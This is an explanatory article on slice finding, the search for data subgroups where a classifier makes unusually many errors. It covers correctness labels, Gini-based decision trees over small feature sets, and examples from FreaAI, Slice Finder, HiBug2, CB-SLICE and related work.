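# Finding Data Slices Where a Classifier Fails: Decision Trees over Small Feature Combinations

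## Data slices and what an average accuracy hides

Slice finding is a technique for testing machine-learning classifiers. It searches labelled data for groups of records on which a classifier makes unusually many mistakes and describes each group with a short, human-readable rule.

A classifier is a model that assigns each record to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "income above $50,000" and "income of $50,000 or less". Each record is a row in a data table, and each column is a feature. Features can be numeric quantities, such as age and hours worked per week, or categorical labels, such as occupation. Developers judge a classifier on a test set, which contains records that were not used in training and whose true classes are known. Accuracy is the share of test records the model classifies correctly, and the error rate is one minus accuracy.

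Both figures are averages. If a group holds a share *w* of the test records, then

overall accuracy = *w* × (accuracy in the group) + (1 − *w*) × (accuracy outside it).

A small group has little effect on average accuracy, however badly the classifier does on it. The average can also hide poor accuracy on a large group if the classifier does well enough on the rest. In *FreaAI*, a paper on a slice-finding tool from IBM, Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021) trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on the Adult dataset, a widely used extract of US census records. Its accuracy was 85.2% on 14,653 test records, but only 79.7% on the 8,538 people aged 33 to 64. By the formula above, accuracy on everyone else must have been about 93%. The error rate on this age group, more than half of the test set, was therefore nearly three times the rate on the rest.

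### Slices as rules

A data slice is the set of all records that satisfy a short rule on feature values, and its support is the number of records in it. A condition on a numeric feature gives a range. A condition on a categorical feature gives one value or a set of values, and "and" joins conditions on different features. A weak slice is one on which the classifier is markedly less accurate than on the whole dataset. These are some of the weak slices that Ackerman and colleagues found in the Adult data:

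| Rule | Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| age 33 to 64 | 8,538 | 79.7% |
| age 33 to 64 and 41 to 99 working hours per week | 3,019 | 74.9% |
| relationship in category 5 | 692 | 69.9% |
| education level 15 or 16 and relationship in categories 1 to 4 | 122 | 68.0% |
| 40 to 43 working hours per week and work class in category 5 | 141 | 67.3% |

The category numbers are codes for labels such as "husband" or "self-employed". Slices may overlap, and the slice in the second row of the table is entirely contained in the slice in the first.

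### The census income example

The standard illustration comes from *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a tool named Slice Finder. The researchers also trained a random forest on the census data, but they measured its performance by log loss. Log loss is the average, over all records, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A perfect classifier scores 0, and one that always gives the true class a probability of 50% scores 0.693.

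| Slice | Log loss | Records | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 30,000 | – |
| Men | 0.41 | 20,000 | 0.28 |
| Women | 0.22 | 10,000 | −0.29 |
| Professional-specialty occupations | 0.45 | 4,000 | 0.18 |
| High-school graduates | 0.33 | 9,800 | −0.05 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.44 | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 0.49 | 1,600 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 0.56 | 400 | 0.33 |

The overall loss of 0.35 averages a loss of 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women. A developer who saw only the average might well accept it, because it is about half the loss from blind guessing. Loss also rises with each further degree, and for people with doctorates it is closer to the loss from guessing than to the overall loss. They make up little more than 1% of the records, so bringing their loss down to the average would lower the overall loss by only 0.003.

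The last column shows effect size, which is the difference between the loss in a slice and the loss on all other records, divided by the spread of the individual losses. Professionals have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size because the comparison group differs. Men are compared with women, whose loss is 0.22, while professionals are compared with everyone in other occupations, whose loss works out to about 0.33.

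### What makes a slice useful

Chung and colleagues look for slices that are large, have a high loss, and are defined by a rule with few conditions. Repairing a small slice would do little for the classifier as a whole, and a long rule makes it hard to tell what the records have in common.

These demands conflict. Adding a condition to a rule can only remove records, and as slices get smaller, some will have more extreme accuracies. In the limit, a single misclassified record is a slice with an accuracy of zero, which is useless. Chung and colleagues give the example of a rule that selects everyone in Germany, which may cover too many people for the loss to differ much from that of other countries. Narrowing it to German men aged 30 may raise the loss, but leaves few records.

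One response is to combine size and severity into a single score, as subgroup discovery, an older branch of data mining, has long done. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) gives the general form as the number of records raised to a power α between 0 and 1, times a measure of how far the group departs from the average. *Subgroup Discovery in Unstructured Data* (2022) explains that a low α favours small groups with large deviations, while a high α favours large groups even if their deviation is slight. In the Adult results, the slice "age 33 to 64" falls 5.5 percentage points short of overall accuracy on 8,538 records, and the slice of people with capital gains between 3,942 and 4,934 falls 16.4 points short on 122 records. At α = 1 the score is the number of errors beyond what the average would predict, which is about 470 for the age slice and 20 for the capital-gains slice. At α = 0 the capital-gains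 slice scores much higher. The order flips near α = 0.26, and the data don't determine which side of that value an analyst should choose.

Chung and colleagues reject a weighted score because users have no clear idea how to trade size against loss. They prefer to have the user set a threshold. The method described in the following sections also uses thresholds, with separate minimums for size and inaccuracy.

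Another option is to give up readable rules and use a clustering algorithm to group similar records. Some of the clusters will have high error rates. Ackerman and colleagues tried several such algorithms and found groups on which the classifier did badly, but they struggled to identify the responsible features automatically, so a developer had little to act on.

There are too many possible rules to check by hand. Fifteen features with ten possible values each allow 150 rules with one condition, 10,500 with two and 455,000 with three, and merging neighbouring values into ranges adds more. The search needs an algorithm that proposes good ranges and a safeguard against groups whose accuracy looks low only by chance.

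### Decision trees and Gini impurity

A decision tree predicts a label from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about feature values. Training starts with all records in one node, the root. The algorithm tries every feature and every useful threshold, uses the best combination to split the records into a left and a right node, and repeats the process in each. It stops at a maximum depth or when a node has too few records. The end nodes are called leaves.

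"Best" means that the labels within each new node are as uniform as possible. The usual yardstick is Gini impurity, for which scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to a popular programming library, gives the formula

*H* = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ),

where *p*ₖ is the share of records in the node with label *k*. With only two labels this equals 2*p*(1 − *p*). It is 0 when all records carry the same label and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the labels are evenly mixed. The algorithm chooses the split with the lowest average impurity, weighting each of the two nodes by its number of records.

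Suppose a classifier got 80 of 100 records right and 20 wrong, and the tree has to separate the correct predictions from the errors. Impurity at the root is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A split at age 30 might give two nodes of 50 records, with 8 and 12 errors. Their impurities are 0.269 and 0.365, and the average of 0.317 is barely lower than at the root. A split at 40 working hours might leave 3 errors among 60 records on one side and 17 among 40 on the other. The weighted average is then 0.6 × 0.095 + 0.4 × 0.489 = 0.25, so the algorithm splits on hours. The node "more than 40 hours", with an error rate of 42.5%, is already a slice.

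A record reaches a leaf only by meeting every condition on the path from the root, so each leaf can be read as a rule. The scikit-learn guide shows a small tree for the iris flower dataset that splits first at a petal width of 0.80 cm, then splits the wider petals again at 1.75 cm. The rule for the middle leaf is therefore "petal width above 0.80 cm and at most 1.75 cm". Two splits on age can produce a band such as 33 to 64 in the same way, without anyone choosing its limits beforehand.

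The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each node without looking ahead, so it can miss a pair of conditions that is informative only in combination. Finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

A p-value helps show whether a slice's errors could be due to chance. It is the probability that a set of the same size, drawn at random from the test set, would contain at least as many errors as the slice. A small p-value, by convention below 0.05, means that chance alone would rarely produce so many errors.

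People often misread a slice's p-value as the probability that the slice is a fluke, or as a measure of how bad the slice is. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

### Where slice finding comes from

Developers compared results across groups long before they had tools to search for those groups. Chung and colleagues list several programs for such comparisons, including TensorFlow Model Analysis, which breaks results down by a feature the user picks, and MLCube, which lets the user explore slices by hand. Such tools rely on the user to suspect the right group. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) object that manual exploration is laborious and may miss important groups.

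Automated search for unusual groups began with subgroup discovery, which *Uncovering structure-property relationships of materials by subgroup discovery* (2016) traces to the early 1990s, when large databases created a demand for descriptions that people could interpret. Gamberger and Lavrač (2011), in *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery*, take their definition of the task from work by Klösgen and Wrobel in the 1990s: given a population and a property of interest, find groups that are as large as possible and as unusual as possible in that property. In their application, the property was coronary heart disease. If the property is instead that the classifier got a record wrong, the task becomes slice finding.

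Researchers in that tradition have since studied classifiers. *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (2025) describes SCaPE, an earlier approach that looks for groups in which a classifier's probability estimates fit the true labels exceptionally well or badly. SubROC builds on SCaPE with significance tests and a faster search.

The idea of looking at small combinations comes from software testing. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions must hold at once for a program to fail. For example, a microwave oven that fails only when set to both high power and 20 minutes requires two conditions. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to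 judge. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. No failure in any of the systems required more than six conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends tests that cover every small combination of values.

Barash and colleagues applied the approach to machine learning in 2019. According to the FreaAI paper, they defined meaningful categories by hand, such as "young" or "high-school education", formed slices from combinations of them, and flagged those where performance fell outside the expected range. FreaAI automated the choice of categories by fitting decision trees to sets of one, two or three features.

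Kuhn's counts of software failures do not directly support a limit of three features, because a faulty program fails whenever its conditions hold, while a classifier is only wrong more often inside a weak slice. Ackerman and colleagues rely on their own experience that up to three features "already uncover many problems". They also set the limit because each added condition leaves fewer records to judge by.

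Slice Finder, presented at conferences in 2018 and 2019, searched for slices with either one large decision tree or a systematic pass through combinations of feature values. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a study of differences between language models, credits Chung and colleagues with the term "slice finding". It also notes that early methods can find a slice only if the table already has a column that describes it. For images and text, someone has to supply such columns or use another technique.

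The same rules work for newer systems when the test data has feature columns. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) includes a slice search over language-model test questions, each tagged with yes-or-no properties. In a controlled test, the model got 88% of the questions wrong that had the property "long chain" but not "target late". The paper treats such slices as candidates that still need confirmation.

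### The method in outline

1. Run the classifier on labelled records that it did not see in training.
2. Give each record a correctness label: 1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong.
3. List every set of one, two or three features.
4. Fit a small decision tree to each set, with the correctness label as the target.
5. Read each leaf as a rule and count its records and errors.
6. Keep the leaves that are large enough, inaccurate enough and statistically significant.
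7. Check the surviving slices on separate data.
8. Remove near-duplicates and rank the rest into a short list.

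## Inputs to the search: the correctness label and the features

Before fitting any tree, the analyst chooses how to label the predictions and which features the rules can use. These choices limit which weaknesses the search can find.

### The correctness label

Write *y* for a record's true class and *ŷ* for the class that the classifier predicts. The correctness label is

*Z* = *I*(*y* = *ŷ*),

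where *I* equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Here are five invented records in the style of the census data:

| Record | Age | Weekly hours | True income | Predicted income | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 40 | $50,000 or less | $50,000 or less | 1 |
| 2 | 38 | 50 | above $50,000 | $50,000 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 | above $50,000 | above $50,000 | 1 |
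| 4 | 52 | 45 | $50,000 or less | above $50,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 61 | 20 | $50,000 or less | $50,000 or less | 1 |

The average of *Z* over a set of records is the accuracy on that set, which is 60% here. In an error tree, the share of 1s in a leaf is the accuracy on that slice. Some tools use 1 for an error instead, but this doesn't affect the tree because the Gini impurity 2*p*(1 − *p*) stays the same when *p* and 1 − *p* are swapped.

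The label is computed the same way whether the predictions come from a random forest, a neural network or a set of hand-written rules, so the search doesn't depend on the type of classifier. The number of classes doesn't matter either, as Ackerman and colleagues point out in the FreaAI paper. In one of their datasets, Avila, the task is to identify which of 12 copyists wrote a page of a medieval Bible, but the error tree still separates only two labels, as it does for the census data.

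The search also does not need access to the model. Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors*, a follow-up to FreaAI, note that the features and *Z* are enough. A tester can therefore examine a supplier's classifier from a file of past predictions. The same paper compares slices with a common way of locating likely errors: flagging records on which the classifier reports low confidence. That method requires the model's probability estimates, which may be unavailable or may not correspond to its errors. It also does not tell a developer what the flagged records have in common, only that, for example, 10% of the records have a confidence below 0.3.

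### What the label leaves out

Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and predict the likeliest one. Suppose the classifier gave the five people these probabilities of earning more than $50,000:

| Record | Probability of income above $50,000 | *Z* | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
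| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | 3.51 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.230 |

Records 2 and 5 have nearly the same probability, close to the decision threshold, but record 2 is labeled an error and record 5 a success. Record 4 is a confident mistake, but it gets the same label as record 2.

The label also merges different kinds of error. Record 2 is a false negative, meaning that the classifier missed a high earner, and record 4 is a false positive, but both are labeled 0. If a classifier has a 10% error rate, split evenly between the two kinds, then a slice of 200 people with 20 errors, all false negatives, has the same error rate as the whole dataset. A search on *Z* will pass over this slice, even though false negatives are twice as common in it as average. With more classes, the label merges more kinds of error. For twelve copyists, 132 combinations of true and predicted class count as errors, and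 all of them become a 0.

Adding the predicted class to the table as a feature recovers part of this. A rule such as "predicted copyist F and narrow margins" then shows which predictions to distrust, even on new records whose true class is unknown. Rules that use the true class can't be applied to those records, which is a good reason to leave that column out.

### Alternatives to the correctness label

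Chung and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with each record's **log loss**, the negative logarithm of the probability of its true class. It suits applications that use the probability itself, for instance to rank loan applicants or to set a cut-off later. Correctly classified records also carry some information, which helps when errors are few. But log loss has no upper limit, so a few records can make a whole slice look weak. In the table, record 4 alone accounts for more than two thirds of the total. Squared error, the square of the gap between 1 and the probability of the true class, never exceeds 1. A simpler bounded option is one minus the probability of the true class. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes this as the original input to SliceLine, a search algorithm covered in a later section, but uses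 a 0/1 label instead.

**Squared error for numeric predictions.** If a model predicts a quantity, such as a house price, almost no prediction is exactly right, so *Z* is useless. The squared difference between the predicted and true values replaces it. A later section explains how to split such errors into bias and variance. Every model has a worst 10% of predictions, as Ackerman and colleagues observe, so labeling those predictions as errors to get a binary label again would not show that the model has a fault.

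Any numeric label requires a regression tree, which chooses the splits that most reduce the variance of the loss within the nodes. The significance test must also compare average losses instead of counting errors.

**A separate label for each type of error** is the better choice when one type is much more serious than the other, as a missed tumour is compared with a false alarm. A search for false negatives keeps only the records whose true class is positive and computes *Z* on those, so the error rate of a slice is its false-negative rate. Marking the false negatives in the full dataset would be misleading, because a slice with many positive records would tend to contain more of them even if the classifier misses positives there at its usual rate. The drawback of separate searches is that each has fewer records to work with.

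**The difference between two models.** Before replacing a classifier, a developer may want to know where the new one is worse. Chung and colleagues subtract the old model's loss from the new model's and treat the result as the loss of a single model. With correctness labels, this is the old *Z* minus the new *Z*, which is 1 where only the new model is wrong, −1 where only the old model is wrong, and 0 elsewhere. Overall accuracy can miss these changes. Two models with 85% accuracy may be wrong on entirely different records, which together make up 30% of the data.

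Chung and colleagues also point out that the loss can measure faults in the data instead of a model's errors. If each record's score is the number of missing or impossible values in it, the same search finds the slices where the data is faulty.

### Records the classifier has not seen

The correctness labels should come from data not used in training. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that deep neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few remaining mistakes carry little information about how the model will do on new records.

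Random forests have the same problem. On the Avila data, the classifier in the FreaAI paper was 97.9% accurate on test records, while the lower end of the confidence interval for its training accuracy was 99.92%. A search of the training data still returned "weak" slices. One of them had two errors in 172 records, an accuracy of 98.8%, which is higher than the classifier's overall test accuracy. A search of the training data cannot find errors that appear only on new records, which are usually the ones of practical interest.

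Test data is often scarce, and some of it must be held out to check the slices afterwards. Cross-validation can make more records available for the search. The developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains ten models that each leave out one part, and assigns each record's correctness label using the model that did not train on it. The errors then come from ten slightly different models, so the slices describe the training procedure more than the deployed classifier.

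### When errors are rare

An accurate classifier makes few errors for the search to learn from. FreaAI also tests a classifier that assigns frog calls to families of frogs, using the Anuran dataset. It was 98% accurate on 2,159 test records, which leaves about 43 errors. If half of the records are set aside for checking, an error tree has only about 20 errors to learn from.

One might expect the search to come back nearly empty. In Ackerman, Dube and colleagues (2021), *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices*, the opposite happened. The researchers split each of several datasets in half 50 times and ran the slice finder on one of the halves. These are the averages for the census and frog data, with error counts that follow from the totals in the paper:

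| Dataset | Records searched | Errors among them | Weak slices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 7,326 | about 1,090 | 187 |
| Anuran (frog calls) | 1,079 | about 20 | 771 |

The search found almost 40 slices for every error in the frog data, and all of them had passed a basic significance test. Many of the slices must therefore describe the same few errors. The test is easy to pass when errors are this rare. If 20 of 1,079 records are errors, a random set of ten will contain two or more of them only 1.3% of the time, so any leaf of ten records with two errors has a p-value well below 0.05. A search that fits thousands of trees will find many such leaves.

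Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues compared rules built from slices with flagging low-confidence records. The slice rules scored better overall on three datasets, but the confidence method did better than their best slice-based methods on Avila, where the error rate was 3%. They concluded that Avila had too few errors for the slices to carry over well to new data. When errors are this rare, the best remedy is more labelled data. If none is available, log loss at least uses the near misses as well as the mistakes.

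### Features that the classifier does not use

The features in the table can be any columns whose values are known for every record, including ones the classifier never used. For example, the drift study examined 568 mammograms from a medical provider. A neural network had classified each image as showing a tumour or not, using only the pixels, and got 236 wrong. The slice search used 130 facts about the patient and the examination, including race, religion, earlier tests and biopsies, the size and position of lumps, and details of the imaging machine.

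On half of the images, the search found 29 weak slices on average. Each slice used a single feature, and only about a fifth of the features appeared in any slice. Together the slices contained 95% of the errors. The researchers welcome this concentration because it leaves a developer with fewer features to investigate. The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, though, because the classifier's error rate of 41.5% on a two-class problem is not far from guessing, and a classifier this weak needs attention everywhere. The study also used the slices to detect changes in incoming data, which a later section covers.

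Where no such records exist, software can compute simple features from the data. Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues suggest image size and contrast, or the length of a text and the number of dictionary words in it. These features take very little computation and mean the same thing for every record, but they capture little about content, such as whether a photograph shows a cyclist at night.

### Attributes for images

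One way to turn the content of an image into columns is to choose a list of attributes in advance. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models* uses such a list, so its slices look like ordinary table rules, such as "gender male and occlusion between 0.9 and 1.0", where occlusion is how much of the person is hidden.

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, have OpenAI's GPT models write the list of attributes. They show GPT pairs of images from the dataset and ask which attributes distinguish them. They also ask which properties would make the task hard. The attributes describe the main object, the background or the whole image, and each has a fixed set of possible values, such as "standing" and "lying down" for a pose. GPT then assigns every image a value for each attribute. This produces a table of categorical features, and the program goes through their combinations.

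The researchers tried this on five kinds of bear from ImageNet, a large public image collection. They counted a slice if it held at least 10 images and its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the average. Using three attributes at a time, they found 1,086 such slices for the classifier ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. CLIP and BLIP are models trained on images and text together. One slice contained white teddy bears that were not holding anything, which ResNet18 tended to mistake for polar bears.

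Many of the 1,086 slices may be flukes. ResNet18's accuracy before any repair was 78%, and at that level about one in 20 random sets of ten images would fall below the accuracy threshold by chance. A repair experiment provides better evidence. Adding 500 training images chosen from the weakest slices raised accuracy on separate test images from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. Choosing images from the weakest slices therefore accounts for about two points of the gain, and extra data of any kind accounts for the rest.

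HiBug2's feature values are less certain than recorded columns because GPT assigns them. Chen and colleagues argue that occasional tagging errors will not change a slice's average. That is reasonable if the slice is large and the errors are random. But in a slice of ten images, one wrong tag can shift the accuracy by about ten points, and the errors are unlikely to be random if GPT mistags the same blurred images that the classifier gets wrong.

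#### Learned concepts

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, take the features from inside the classifier. Their method requires a concept bottleneck model, a neural network that first predicts a set of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The method has three steps:

1. Among the misclassified validation images, change one concept at a time and measure how much the predicted class probabilities move. Keep the concepts with the largest effect for each class.
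2. Cluster the misclassified images by their scores on those concepts. Each cluster is a slice.
3. Describe each slice by the concepts that do most to determine which images belong to it.

The researchers tested CB-SLICE on datasets with known weaknesses. In one, each image shows two handwritten digits and the model predicts their sum. They coloured 90% of the "1, 1" pairs red so that the model would rely on the colour and fail on the rest. For each known weak slice, they took the discovered slice that matched it best and measured the fraction of its ten most typical images that belonged to the known slice (Precision@10). With one way of training the bottleneck model, CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on four datasets, while the best competing method on each scored between 0.50 and 0.86.

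The comparison favours CB-SLICE because the researchers included the decisive attributes among the concepts. The digit data has a concept for "red". The bird data has concepts for the background, and the classifier confuses land birds and water birds when the background is unusual. HiBug2, one of the competitors, had to generate its own attributes.

With all this annotation, CB-SLICE can locate a fault more precisely than a table rule can. The fault lies in the model's first stage if it got a slice's concepts wrong, and in the second if it predicted the concepts correctly but still got the class wrong, often because the combination was rare in training. The method lacks the independence from the classifier that *Z* provides. It also can't measure a slice's error rate, because it forms slices from misclassified images only. A cluster of land birds on water shows that such errors occur but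 not how often, and the model got about 80% of the land birds on water right.

#### Hypotheses in plain language

Some weaknesses of object detectors, which find and label the objects in an image, are hard to express as a list of attributes. For example, "a dumpster that looks like a truck" describes a resemblance, and "a bicycle partly hidden by a person" describes a relation between two objects. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "hidden" would also fit a person partly hidden by a bicycle.

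In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the candidate slices are therefore whole phrases. A language model proposes them, partly from general knowledge of what makes the task difficult and partly from captions of the dataset's images. For each phrase and each object, a vision-language model answers whether the phrase applies. The phrase's score for that object is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *GH-ESD* keeps a phrase if the detector's errors become more frequent as the score rises, because a phrase that correctly describes a weakness should fit the failures best.

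To test the method, they built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images. Three specialists defined 42 weaknesses, half of them for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On the detection part, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73 and HiBug2 reached 0.63. The researchers also reported the two types of error separately:

| Precision@10 | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
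| All errors | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Objects the detector missed | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Objects it reported wrongly | 0.64 | 0.51 |

GH-ESD also produced a much shorter list, with 102 phrases against 3,666 tag combinations. Of the phrases, 74% matched a weakness on the specialists' list, compared with 36% of the combinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro both generated the phrases and judged the matches, so the judgements may be biased towards its own wording. The benchmark is also cleaner than real data, because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined weaknesses with the correct answer. This removed the scattered errors that usually make slice finding difficult.

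The main disadvantage of a scored phrase compared with a table rule is that it has no sharp boundary. The rule "age 33 to 64" always selects the same people, so anyone can count them, whereas the number of bicycles "partly hidden by a person" depends on the vision-language model and the score threshold.

### Slices for language models

Texts can get columns in the same way as images. *Measurement Under Selection*, for example, uses yes-or-no tags on test questions. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool that adds a column on demand. The user describes a property in words, and a language model marks the records that have it. SemSlicer doesn't need existing features, but the user must already suspect the right property.

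*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts from examples instead of a description. Its method trains a small detector for a slice and repeatedly asks a person whether a particular text belongs to it. The method chooses the texts for which the detector's predictions are least certain, because those answers improve the detector the most. The researchers tested it on online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, as features. In these tests, the dataset's labels replaced the person's answers.

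For a slice defined by the reader reaction "disagree", the best detector reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 of the 12,504 available answers. How good that is depends on how common the slice is, since a detector that labels every comment "no" is right about every comment outside it. A few hundred answers were enough for comments about women or Christians, which share a vocabulary, while some detectors for reactions such as "sad" barely improved with fewer than 1,000. The result is a trained detector with no rule that a person could read, and someone has to notice the pattern before the questions can begin.

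*BehaviorBox* uses the difference between two models as its label and needs no description or examples. Text generation often has no single right answer, so the method compares the probabilities that two language models assign to each word of an existing text. It represents each word by 768 numbers that capture its meaning in context, plus the two probabilities. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features, then represents each word using a few of 3,000 features. The method keeps the features whose most typical words have a median difference of more than 0.1 in probability between the models, or a typical ratio of more than about 2.7. Another language model proposes a name for each feature, and the researchers correct it where necessary.

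They applied this to about 80 million words and to several versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two older families of open models. The usual summary measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 9.9, and its chat version did much worse, at 13.9. Yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two, many of them in dialogue and narrative. The base 7-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, but comparisons between the two families produced the most features.

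The researchers then tested whether such features predict what the models write on their own. They picked eight character strings that one model should produce more often than the other, and the difference was significant for six. This is fair support for the features, but a BehaviorBox slice is still less precise than a table rule. It consists of at most 50 typical words and a name added afterwards, so it doesn't show how often the pattern occurs or how large the gap is across all cases.

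### Weaknesses without a matching feature

Suppose a classifier for street photographs fails in the rain and the table has no column for weather. Then no rule can directly select the rainy photographs. If rain is more common in certain months and the table records the date, the search may report "October to December" and lead the developer to investigate the wrong cause. If no column is related to rain, the errors are spread across all slices and look like noise. The FreaAI paper acknowledges that the tool finds "only issues for which data exists" and recommends adding features by hand to cover requirements that the table does not reflect.

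The test set can also lack the relevant records. If it has only two rainy photographs, the search will not find the weakness even if a weather column exists. Chen and colleagues try to address this by guessing which other slices might be weak. They either swap one attribute value in a known weak slice for a similar one or ask GPT which combinations are likely to be difficult. On the slices that GPT suggested for the bear classifier, performance was 18.4% below the overall level. Confirming such a guess still requires new labelled images.

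More columns make the search larger, however. The 13 features of the census data form 377 sets of one, two or three features, while the 130 features of the mammography data form 366,275. Each set would need its own tree and would add chances of a false alarm. Features that someone adds after looking at the errors may also fit only those errors. *Measurement Under Selection* therefore accepts AI-generated attributes as candidates only if the validation is separate from the step that proposed them.

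## Fitting a decision tree to every small set of features

Once every record has a correctness label, the search is a loop over sets of features. Ackerman and colleagues list its steps in their follow-up to the FreaAI paper. In pseudocode it looks like this:

```
Z = 1 for each correct prediction, 0 for each error
candidates = []
for k in 1, 2, 3:
    for each set F of k features:
        tree = decision tree fitted to Z, using only the columns in F
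        for each node of the tree below the root:
            rule = conditions on the path from the root to the node
            add (rule, number of records, number of errors) to candidates
return candidates
```

Filters for size, accuracy and significance, which the next section describes, then reduce the list.

Each rule can use at most three features, because its tree has no other columns to split on. The original FreaAI examined every split in a tree, whereas the later version keeps only the leaves. The later version can therefore miss a broad group on which the classifier performs poorly throughout. For example, if a tree separates people aged 33 to 64 and then divides them again at 45 and 52, a search of the leaves reports three narrow bands instead of the wide one.

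### The number of trees

With *p* features, the loop fits C(*p*,1) + C(*p*,2) + C(*p*,3) trees, where C(*p*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *p*.

| Data | Features | Single features | Pairs | Triples | Total | Total with sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 13 | 13 | 78 | 286 | 377 | 1,092 |
| Frog calls | 22 | 22 | 231 | 1,540 | 1,793 | 9,108 |
| Mammography | 130 | 130 | 8,385 | 357,760 | 366,275 | 11,725,155 |

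The number of trees grows roughly with the cube of the number of features, so doubling the features means about eight times as many trees. The trees are independent, so several processors can share the work. Each feature in the census data belongs to 79 of the 377 sets: one on its own, 12 pairs and 66 triples. A weak slice on a single feature can therefore turn up in dozens of trees.

Deepchecks' *Weak Segments Performance*, the guide to a similar check in a software library for testing models, describes a search that needs less computation. It fits trees only to pairs of the features that matter most to the classifier. Choosing ten features from 130 gives 45 pairs instead of 8,385. But a feature with little influence on the predictions can still identify the records where the predictions are wrong. In the mammography study, the patient data had no influence on the predictions because the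 network used only the pixels.

The loop covers every set of up to three features but not every slice, because the greedy algorithm chooses the cut points within each set. The census data has whole-number ages from 17 to 90, which allow 2,775 ranges. A tree on age alone with three levels of splits produces at most eight of those ranges as leaves, and one of the others may have a higher error rate. In the original paper, Ackerman and colleagues accept that FreaAI may not find every weak slice.

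### A worked example

In an invented example, a classifier made 120 errors on 1,000 loan applications. Each application has two features: whether the applicant applied online or at a branch, and how long they had been in their job.

| | Employed under two years | Employed two years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 40 errors in 100 (40%) | 30 errors in 400 (7.5%) |
| Branch | 15 errors in 150 (10%) | 35 errors in 350 (10%) |

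The overall error rate is 12%, so the impurity at the root is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.2112. The algorithm compares two possible splits:

- **Employment** gives 250 records with 55 errors and 750 records with 65. Their impurities are 0.3432 and 0.1583, and the weighted average is 0.2045. Impurity falls by about 0.0067.
- **Channel** gives 500 records with 70 errors and 500 with 50. The weighted average is 0.2104, so impurity falls by only 0.0008.

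The tree therefore splits on employment. Among the 250 people with short employment, it then splits on channel, which lowers the impurity of that node from 0.3432 to 0.3000. This produces the leaf "online and employed under two years", which has an error rate of 40% and holds a tenth of the records and a third of the errors. The trees on single features can't isolate this group. The employment tree finds a group with an error rate of 22%, and the channel tree finds one with an error rate of 14%.

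With two labels, the fall in impurity has a simple form:

fall in impurity = 2*w*(1 − *w*)*d*²,

where *w* is the share of records on one side of the split and *d* is the difference between the two error rates. For employment this is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.133², which again gives 0.0067. The formula shows that size counts for a lot. Separating a group of ten loans with five errors would lower the impurity by 0.0029. Dividing the 1,000 records in half would do as much with error rates only 7.6 percentage points apart. A tree thus tends to make broad, mild splits first, and it may reach its depth limit before it isolates a small group with many errors.

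### Why the tree's own accuracy does not matter

A classification tree predicts the more common label in each leaf. All four leaves in the loan example contain more correct predictions than errors, so the error tree predicts "correct" for every application and has an accuracy of 88%. Its predictions don't distinguish errors from correct predictions, but the tree still isolates a slice with more than three times the average error rate.

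For this reason, FreaAI ignores the tree's accuracy. It uses the tree only to generate rules, then counts the records and the classifier's errors under each rule directly. A tree is useful if the classifier's error rate is high in even one leaf, even if the other leaves are close to the average.

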